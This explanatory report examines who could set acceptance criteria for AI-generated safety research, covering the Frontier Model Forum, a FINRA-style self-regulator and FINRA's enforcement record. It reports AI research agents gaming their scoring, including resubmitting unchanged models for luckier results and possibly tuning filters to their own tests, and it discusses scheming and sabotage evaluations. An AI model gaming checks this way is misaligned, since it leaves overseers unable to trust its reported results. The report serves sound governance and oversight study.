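# Industry Consortia and Self-Regulatory Organizations as Setters of Acceptance Criteria for AI-Generated Safety Work

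## AI-generated safety work and the rules for accepting it

AI-generated safety work is research, tests, code, proofs or arguments about AI safety produced entirely or mostly by AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now delegate part of their safety research to their models and might rely on the results when deciding whether to release the next model. An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that safety work must meet before anyone can rely on it in such a decision. Somebody has to set these criteria, and the candidates range from the developers' own associations to government.

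### What AI systems now produce

Much of the work belongs to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the experiment reported in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This problem is a stand-in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and read one another's findings, and after five more days they had closed 97%, for about $18,000. Their best method carried over well to mathematics (94%) and less well to coding (47%). When the researchers tried a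 leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they saw no statistically significant gain.

By August 2026, researchers were applying the approach to a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five Claude agents to ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. On all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on these examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment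 audit, while the released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

AI systems also write the tests. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) presented a tool that turns a researcher's description of a behaviour into a full evaluation. One model invents scenarios and plays the user in conversations with the model under test, and another scores each conversation from 1 to 10. They used the tool to build benchmarks for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models, all within a few days. They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand to check the scores. The best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, which is good, though the sample is small.

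Machine-checked proofs are the newest product, though the striking examples come from software security rather than AI safety. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026); such work used to take experts years. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read them. People do have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which define what "secure" means and describe how the processor behaves, because a wrong definition would yield a valid proof of the wrong thing.

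### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

A proof checker can replace human review only where someone can state the goal exactly, so people still have to judge most safety work. The agents in the ten-failure experiment produced 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues note is far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At the researchers' rate, a review that spent one hour on each method would take one person 40 working weeks and cost about $240,000.

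For now, the agents' ideas are not hard to follow. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the nine-agent experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than thinking up those solutions would have. They still expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing the evaluations that score them, partly because their agents gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

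Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic about review in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. One fuzzy task is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a stronger successor. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train their models on human approval, so the errors that survive in AI-written research will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some will also be errors that a human researcher is unlikely to make or look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model under test that it is being tested.

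Other fields can tolerate many undetected errors because later work exposes them. In alignment, an error could come to light only after a developer has released a dangerous model. This argument is partly a forecast, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are easy to catch. AI reviewers could ease the burden of checking, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents cannot yet locate hacks (shortcuts that raise a score without doing the task) well enough.

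### A worked example

Suppose a team of AI agents builds a safety filter, a program that reads each request to a model and blocks the dangerous ones. The agents test it on n dangerous requests, and it blocks them all. They report that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. How large does n have to be to support that claim?

If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

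(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. A filter with a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would produce that result less than one time in twenty.

A hundred clean trials, the size of one suite in the Bloom benchmarks, would support only a claim of "under 3%". Bloom measures how common a behaviour is and does not certify that it is rare. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need roughly 4,750 trials to claim "under 0.1%". A good filter that misses 1 request in 10,000 would still miss at least one in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time, and so fail the test.

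The agents could do this arithmetic themselves, but a rule-setter has to decide the rest, starting with the threshold. Both the 1 in 1,000 threshold and the 95% confidence level are choices; at 99% confidence, the team would need about 4,600 clean trials. Whether 1 in 1,000 is tolerable depends on what gets through and how often people try. If people made a million dangerous requests a year, a filter that missed 1 in 1,000 would let 1,000 through. That may be acceptable for requests for pirated software, but it is far too many for requests about how to make a pathogen.

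Who designs the trials probably matters more than any of these numbers. The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the filter will receive in use. Three thousand rewordings of the same thirty requests are closer to thirty trials, and thirty trials without a failure put the bound near 10%. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls how many scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios with four variations on each. The choice of model to run the scenarios also matters. When Gupta and colleagues changed it, the measured gap between a normal model and one with a particular planted quirk fell from about six points to one.

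A team that writes its own trials can therefore end up with trials that suit its filter, even if it is honest. It can also do this deliberately to game a criterion, which means meeting the criterion as worded without having the property it stands for. One response is to have someone other than the developer run the test. Anthropic passed development of Petri, its AI-run toolbox of alignment tests, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral. A person or model must also judge whether each trial counts as a miss. If the judge recognises only nine misses in ten, the number of clean trials needed rises from 3,000 to about 3,330.

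A rule-setter would also want the log of every attempt, along with the code, the trial requests and the filter's answers. A clean run means little unless the reader knows how many runs came before it. A filter that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, but if the agents test twenty such filters, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' most common form of cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The rule-setter could also require, as Chen and colleagues did, the agent to write a description of its method, which the system freezes before any result exists. Wen and colleagues point out that agents record every dead end by default, so these demands would be lighter for them than for human researchers, who mostly publish their successes.

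Someone must rerun the work, or at least a sample of it. This could be a second team at the same company, a rival's staff, a government laboratory or an external auditor. The rule-setter also has to define "rerun". Repeating the same 3,000 trials would expose invented results and coding mistakes. Fresh trials would expose a filter that the agents had tuned to the old ones, and trials in the real product might expose more, as the production test on Claude Sonnet 4 did. If another AI system reruns the work, its independence is also questionable, because agents that share weights or training data may share errors.

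Finally, a failure must have consequences. The mildest is that the agents repair the filter and try again on new trials, because the old ones have shown them where to patch. In more serious cases, the developer cannot count the filter as a reason to release a model, or must withdraw a model already in use. Within a single experiment, the consequence can be automatic. The evaluator that Chen and colleagues built did not score any method that lacked approval, and any edit to the code required new approval. There is no such automatic check between companies, and the candidate rule-setters differ considerably in what they could do to a company that failed.

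### Accepting research and accepting a model

The filter example is about accepting a piece of research, meaning a claim and the evidence for it. Accepting a model is a separate decision that a developer may release an AI system or keep it in use. If a sound experiment shows that a model is dangerous, for example, the right course is to accept the research and refuse the model.

A decision about a model draws on many pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues call the combined judgement an overall safety assessment, and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They describe two ways it can go wrong. A piece of research may contain an error that nobody notices, or every piece may be correct but the people who combine them may misjudge how far the pieces depend on one another. For example,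 if the same AI judge scored three tests that all indicated a model was honest, a blind spot in that judge would undermine all three results. Criteria for individual pieces of research would help catch unnoticed errors, but would do much less to prevent misjudgements about how the pieces depend on one another.

Many decisions about models can also depend on a single piece of safety work. Petri has been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. A flaw in the tool could recur in each of those assessments, and checking the models one at a time might never reveal it.

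Most current proposals would have some body test, certify or license AI systems, usually before release. They contain much less about the AI-written research on which a developer's safety claims may rest. Applying them to that research is not always sound, because an inspector who is good at testing finished models may have no particular skill at judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

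### Who might write the criteria

An industry consortium is a voluntary association of companies that shares information and publishes guidance but cannot compel its members. Frontier developers already have one, the Frontier Model Forum.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The kind discussed here answers to a supervising agency, a government body that approves the SRO's rules, hears appeals and can act if the SRO does not. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States.

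In operator peer review, experienced staff from other companies inspect a company's operations. The American nuclear industry does this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This practice is different from the peer review of journal papers.

Government could also write the criteria itself, in a statute or through an agency, and check the work with its own staff or with external auditors. Any rule-setter is at risk of regulatory capture, which means coming to serve the companies it ought to restrain.

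## Criteria written by the developers: the Frontier Model Forum

One argument for letting developers write the acceptance criteria is that they hold the models, the computing power, the unpublished results and most of the experts. A rule-setter without access to these would partly be guessing at how AI-written research fails. Much of what outsiders know about how AI research agents cheat comes from experiments that Anthropic ran on its own models and then published, and only Anthropic could have tried the agents' method in its own production training.

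In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) makes a similar point about regulating AI models. Much of what a regulator needs to know is proprietary or known only to insiders, and government pay and hiring rules make those insiders hard to recruit. Thomas favours a supervised SRO over a voluntary consortium, but the argument about knowledge supports either.

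Developers' inside knowledge helps in testing the safety filter. The most useful test requests are ones that have already got past a real filter, and developers see those in their own products. Publishing these requests would help more attackers, but developers can share them with one another in confidence.

A consortium can also move quickly because it needs no statute or public comment period. Once its members agree, it can revise a document in weeks. The Frontier Model Forum published four long technical reports between April 22 and August 4, 2025, but its *Publications* page, whose latest entry dates from July 31, 2026, lists no second edition of any of them.

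Companies may also tell more to a body that cannot punish them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies stop sharing information once they fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for a rival. For example, engineers who discovered that their agents had tuned a filter to its own test set might tell their peers but not an inspector. The claim is plausible, but the Forum has an interest in it and gives no data to support it.

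### Who belongs and who decides

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in May 2026. The most notable American developer outside the Forum is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and no Chinese developer belongs.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be nearly a year behind the leaders and still qualify for membership, provided it also has a record of safety work and intends to contribute to the Forum's work.

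The Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, the category for business associations, and is funded by member fees. It says it does not lobby, but it answers government consultations, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, all from member companies, with one from each. Four of the six hold posts in policy or public affairs. According to the Forum's *Our purpose* page, the founders planned an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but the annual report does not mention one.

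The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The annual report gives no staff count, but if each employee cost $200,000 a year, $3 million would pay for 15 people. That is enough to convene experts and edit documents, but hardly enough to check the members' safety work. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, spending one hour on each method from the ten-failure experiment would use about 8% of the Forum's 2025 revenue. With a budget this small, the Forum has to rely largely on its members for the expertise in its publications.

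The Frontier Model Forum has workstreams on biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and frontier AI frameworks, and now lists one on nuclear risks. None is devoted to research done by AI.

The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme funded by the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant produced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting experiments with viruses, which both developers and regulators can use. An acceptance criterion for AI-generated work would need tests like this, built by someone other than the developer. The Forum took over the fund after the nonprofit that originally managed it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so the developers' own association now manages the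 grants.

### What the Forum has produced

Nearly everything the Forum publishes is about accepting models. Its main product is a series of five technical reports on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add. All six members have one, and the newest report in the series, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), notes that all six treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

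The series began with the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes three ways to test for a dangerous capability. The least demanding is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A developer can also test the model for a specific skill that novices lack and would need to make, say, a biological weapon. The most demanding method simulates a large part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and measures the difference in their success. These distinctions are useful, but the Forum calls its account a snapshot of current practice. It adds that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid", which is a standard that a developer would find hard to fail.

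Members differ more on how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates the point at which a capability becomes dangerous without safeguards from the point at which the safeguards are good enough for release. It then compares the baselines the six companies used to measure risk in mid-2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Meta asked whether a model enabled any outcome that existing tools, including other models, did not. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a comparable model without similar protection, provided it said so publicly, stayed stricter than the rival and confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

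A moving baseline has a weakness, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Ten releases that each raised the chance of a disaster by 5% would together raise it by 63%, and each might pass on its own. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) comes closest to providing a shared criterion. It reports "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk. A model that crosses this threshold may need more assessment or stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not define when either is good enough.

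For AI-generated research, the most relevant guidance may be the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a three-page brief from January. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and people can sometimes spot deception or cheating by reading it. The Forum recommends that developers:

- develop and publish tests of how far a reader can rely on this reasoning;
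- avoid training the reasoning to look good;
- prefer model designs that cannot do long reasoning without writing it down;
- weigh the effect on monitoring when they choose algorithms, data and designs.

The second and third norms begin "all else equal", and the Forum allows other considerations to override several of its recommendations. It also declines to recommend that developers publish internal reasoning, because public attention might pressure them to tidy it up. A reviewer who wants to read how an agent reached a result would therefore need confidential access.

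Adoption looks partial so far. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should disclose and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the Forum's leading members, each fall short of disclosing all four. The indicators are not the Forum's own, so the finding suggests that reporting is still uneven but does not measure compliance with the January brief.

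The Forum's most distinctive achievement is the information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary, and recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as model evaluations and safety research. The Forum also set up legal arrangements for the agreement to protect trade secrets and keep members within antitrust law.

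Outsiders know little about how much the members share. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the details of implementation and use unclear. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends, and it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. The update does not count the items shared or name any safeguard that changed as a result.

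None of the three categories explicitly covers AI-generated research. A jailbreak that defeats the filter clearly fits one of them. A finding that agents had submitted the same filter twenty times to get a lucky score would fit only if the members took a broad reading of "model autonomy", one of the listed capabilities of concern.

### How specific the guidance is

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) comes closest to the problem of accepting safety work, because part of it is about checking a developer's evidence as well as testing its model afresh. The Forum describes three such checks:

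- **Replication.** Outsiders rerun the developer's tests. They may rerun everything when the stakes are high, but more often they choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.
- **Methodology review.** Outsiders ask whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A hacking exercise, for example, may test skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real system.
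- **Holistic review.** Outsiders follow the argument from the results to the decision to release. They look for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or assuming that attackers will overlook a simple trick.

All three would transfer well to AI-written research. Replication might reveal a coding mistake in the filter test, and methodology review might reveal that the trial requests were too easy. A holistic reviewer might notice that three reassuring results all depended on the same AI judge.

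The advice is much more specific about what to look for than about how much is enough. It sets no minimum number of trials, maximum error rate or share of results to rerun. It recommends assessors with independent judgement but does not define independence, for example by limiting how much of an assessor's income can come from one developer. The developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look. The phrase "acceptance criteria" appears in a list of documents that reviewers need to see, which implies that the developer has already written the criteria.

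No threshold in the report binds members. The Forum presents the report's contents as current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", and notes that no such standards existed. If an assessor found the evidence for the filter too weak, the guidance would not prevent the developer from relying on it. The Forum planned a follow-up relating the report's terms to established testing standards, but a year later its publications list shows no such document.

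The thresholds that do constrain members are in each company's own framework, which it can rewrite. Thomas cites Anthropic, which abandoned a safety guarantee for new releases and explained the decision by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead".

### What guidance on AI-generated research would need

The Forum has published nothing on when to trust research that AI systems produce. None of the 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates it had listed by July 2026 is on that subject. The Forum does say that developers should test whether their AI systems can automate AI research, because systems that rapidly improved themselves could outpace attempts to govern them. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) also suggests that developers may use generative models to write varied test cases for their safeguards, but gives no advice on how to check those cases.

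A document on the subject could borrow much from the existing reports. For the filter, it would have to start with disclosure of which models wrote the filter, which wrote the trial requests, and which decided whether each trial was a miss. Without this, a reviewer cannot tell whether these parts share a blind spot.

The criterion would also need to limit how often a filter blocks harmless requests, because a filter that blocks every request would pass the 3,000-trial test. The Forum mentions both recall, the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, and precision, the share of blocked requests that are dangerous, but sets no level for either. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter that passes the test wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block about 100 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%, and few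 companies would leave such a filter on for long.

The Forum has partly answered the question of who should choose these limits. It wrote in 2025 that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires public debate and suitable governance structures. The consortium could act on this by writing the test method and letting a government or another outside body set the permitted miss rate.

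The consortium's main advantage is that it can supply the trials. If each of the other five members contributed 600 secret requests, the developer would have the 3,000 it needs, and its own agents would have written none of them. The information-sharing agreement already allows members to use shared jailbreaks in evaluations. A rival might contribute requests that were unreasonably hard or not really dangerous, so someone neutral would have to screen the pool. The members would also have to replace requests after use, and if all five had collected the same popular jailbreaks, the 3,000 trials would be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

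For reruns, I'd expect the Forum's usual advice to work less well than it does for human research.

The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that look right to a reviewer. A random sample would catch some of them. If 5% of a large batch of results are wrong, and a rerun always exposes the error, 20 random reruns have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 59 have a 95% chance.

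The document would have to require the full log of attempts, and it could give assessors confidential access to the agents' written reasoning, in keeping with the January brief. It would also have to state what happens after a failed check. The Forum could ask, but not compel, the developer to stop citing the filter as a reason for release, warn the other members and undergo new trials.

### What the Forum cannot do

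Thomas notes that the Forum, unlike an SRO, has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. A member that ignored a criterion would risk little beyond its reputation among its peers. The annual report lists conditions for joining but no procedure for expelling a member. A developer that disliked a strict criterion could leave, or stay out as xAI has. Because only member companies sit on the board, the people who decide how strict a criterion should be work for the companies whose releases it might delay.

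These gaps matter because developers compete. In Thomas's account, a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. A voluntary criterion does not remove that pressure, and the same difficulty arose in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

Members may speak candidly to the Forum because it cannot penalise them, and the Forum warns against information-sharing arrangements that trigger reporting obligations. If it began to reject members' safety work, they would have a reason to tell it less. Candour is therefore a better argument for using the Forum to exchange lessons than for having it judge safety work.

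Defenders can reply that shared practice often comes before binding rules. Frontier AI frameworks began as company documents. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies followed after signing voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) now draws on such frameworks in its recommendations for future risk-management standards. The Forum's ideas have also reached NIST, the US standards agency, whose workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cover the Forum's sharing arrangements. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" and proposes that Congress build on it.

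The same could happen with AI-generated safety work. A year of trials among the members would show whether a pool of 3,000 secret requests was practical, and a regulator could then base a rule on what had worked. But the members would have to develop a practice and share it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, and found that each included useful details that the others left out. The Forum had barely begun its technical series by then, so the comparison shows where the members started more than what the Forum has achieved since. The Forum has not published even a survey of what members do about AI-generated research. A later regulator might also inherit whatever level of strictness the companies had found comfortable.

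Three of the four founders may already want a firmer arrangement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that they plan a separate body modelled on FINRA and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the current plan has none, and they have not said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

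## How FINRA works and what its record shows

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the three companies' planned body, is a private nonprofit that regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Its record is evidence about supervised self-regulation in general, since FINRA doesn't judge AI models or AI-generated research. Researchers have plenty of this evidence because they can look up the disciplinary history of more than a million brokers.

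### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and left the stock exchanges to police their own members under its supervision. No exchange covered the over-the-counter market, in which dealers trade directly with one another. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their members, and in 1939 they set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to stay in the background. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him describing a government that keeps its shotgun "behind the door" and hopes never to use it.

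At first dealers could stay out of the NASD, but doing so was expensive because members could refuse them the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory for almost all broker-dealers in 1983. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, can withhold only shared information from an outsider such as xAI.

Self-regulation had left gaps, and in 1975 Congress required federal approval or review for more of the industry's rules and penalties. It also gave the SEC more power to change those rules or write its own. In the summer of 2007, the NASD combined with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA, according to FINRA's *The “What to Expect” Webcast Series*.

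### FINRA today

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 brokers, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations, equivalent to about three for every ten firms, and chose which firms to examine by risk. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns. Its software monitors all trading in US-listed shares and options.

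FINRA has budgeted operating expenses of $1.224 billion for 2026 and a staff of 3,812, down from 4,382 the year before, according to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026). The budgeted expenses are about 400 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue, and FINRA would have more employees than member firms.

FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines for the year. The table also includes disgorgement (illicit profits that offenders had to give up), and its figures for earlier years come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

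| Year | Fines and disgorgement ($m) | Restitution to customers ($m) | Firms expelled | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 1 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 7 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 5 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 1 | 187 | 235 |

Over six years FINRA barred 1,289 people and expelled 20 firms. It can expel a small brokerage without much effect on the market. A body with half a dozen AI developers as members would find it much harder to expel one, and would probably have to rely on milder penalties.

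### One rule, from draft to force

Anyone can look up a broker on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free website, which lists customer complaints as well as official penalties. A broker who thinks a complaint is baseless can ask arbitrators to recommend removing it from the record, a process FINRA calls expungement. The arbitrators may agree only if the claim is false, factually impossible or clearly mistaken, or if the broker had no part in the alleged misconduct. A court must then confirm their decision.

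FINRA began to tighten this process with *Regulatory Notice 17-42*, which proposed a roster of specially trained arbitrators for many expungement requests and gave the public until February 5, 2018 to comment. FINRA says its staff usually take a proposal to committees of member firms before the board votes on it, and the board then either asks for comments or sends the proposal to the SEC.

FINRA filed a version of its expungement reform proposal with the SEC in September 2020. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves Finra expungement reform proposal* (2023) reports that investors' lawyers and state regulators objected that it was too weak. FINRA withdrew it the next year after consultations with SEC staff, according to a spokesperson quoted in Longo's *Finra Revives Push to Revise Reps Record Expungement*.

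According to the Federal Register (2023), the second attempt began on July 29, 2022, and the SEC published the proposal for comment on August 15. In November, FINRA answered the comments and amended its text, and the SEC opened formal proceedings on whether to approve the proposal. FINRA amended the text again on April 3, 2023, and the SEC approved it on April 12, the 240th day after publication and normally the last on which the SEC may decide.

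The rule took effect on October 16, 2023, as FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-12* (2023) announced, more than five and a half years after the first comment period closed. When a broker requests expungement separately from a customer's case, FINRA now draws three arbitrators at random from the special roster. Any panel that grants expungement must be unanimous. The broker must file within two years of the end of a customer's case, or within three years of the complaint if there was no case. State regulators can take part.

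The SEC could have rewritten the rule itself, because it may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that it seldom uses this power. It had little need to here, since FINRA withdrew one version after talking to SEC staff and amended the next one twice while the SEC deliberated.

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, complained in its *Comment Letter* that the 2017 draft had been stricter than the final rule. The draft set a one-year time limit and required arbitrators to find that a complaint had no value for protecting investors or for regulators. The final rule changed both provisions in brokers' favour, but it was still tougher than what it replaced, and PIABA welcomed it.

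FINRA can move faster than this. Some limited kinds of rule take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. But a contested rule goes through the full procedure, and an acceptance criterion for AI-generated safety work would surely be contested. For a criterion to come into force now after a process as long as the expungement rule's, FINRA's counterpart for AI would have had to close its first comment period in early 2021, before AI agents could do any such work.

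### One case, from investigation to court

FINRA settles many cases without a hearing. The firm or broker signs an agreement, usually without admitting or denying the findings, and accepts a penalty. A broker who refuses goes before a hearing panel, and can then appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, to the SEC and to a federal court.

John Saad, a broker in Atlanta, went through every stage. In 2006 he claimed a little over $1,100 in expenses from his employer, mostly for a business trip that never happened. The employer found out and fired him. FINRA investigated and filed a complaint in 2007, and a hearing panel barred him from the industry in 2008. The Council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC upheld it in 2010.

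Saad then appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Saad v. SEC* (2013), the court sent the case back because the SEC had not considered possible grounds for leniency, including that Saad's employer had fired him before any regulator was involved. The SEC upheld the bar again. In 2017 the court sent the case back a second time and told the SEC to consider whether a lifetime bar was a punishment or a protection for investors. The court upheld the bar in 2020, fourteen years after the false claims.

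Nobody seriously disputed what Saad had done. The case took years because of disagreement over what penalty was fair. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake would probably fight at least as hard, and it would also have facts to dispute.

The Council that heard Saad's first appeal has since changed. FINRA (2016) proposed a Council of 15 members, most of them from outside the industry, and the SEC approved the proposal.

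### What gives the rules force

Most broker-dealers must belong to FINRA to do business, so expulsion can force a firm to close. For that reason, the same appeals court concluded in a constitutional challenge by the brokerage Alpine Securities that FINRA probably cannot expel a member through an expedited process before the SEC reviews the case.

Members must also pay fees based on their income, trading volume and number of brokers. These fees supply about two-thirds of FINRA's revenue, and no firm can threaten to withdraw its money, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum could. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, and staff pay does not depend on them, which removes one motive for penalising firms unfairly. FINRA is not short of money at the moment. In 2025 the board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, about twice what FINRA imposed in fines.

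FINRA's board has 23 seats, with 12 reserved for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for FINRA's chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates that its nominating committee puts forward.

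A public governor can still have spent a career in the industry. The current ones include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, as well as two former heads of the SEC division that oversees markets. The chair is an industry governor. If the chief executive sided with the industry, a single public governor could decide a vote. The Forum's board, however, has no public members.

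The SEC approves FINRA's rules and examines FINRA itself. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA. The SEC can also bring its own cases against FINRA's members, so they can still face penalties if FINRA is lenient with them.

### Misconduct and rehiring

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) provides the most widely cited evidence on how brokers behave under this system. It uses records on every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people according to Farrell's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it*. The study counts six kinds of record as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, final regulatory penalties, and dismissals after allegations.

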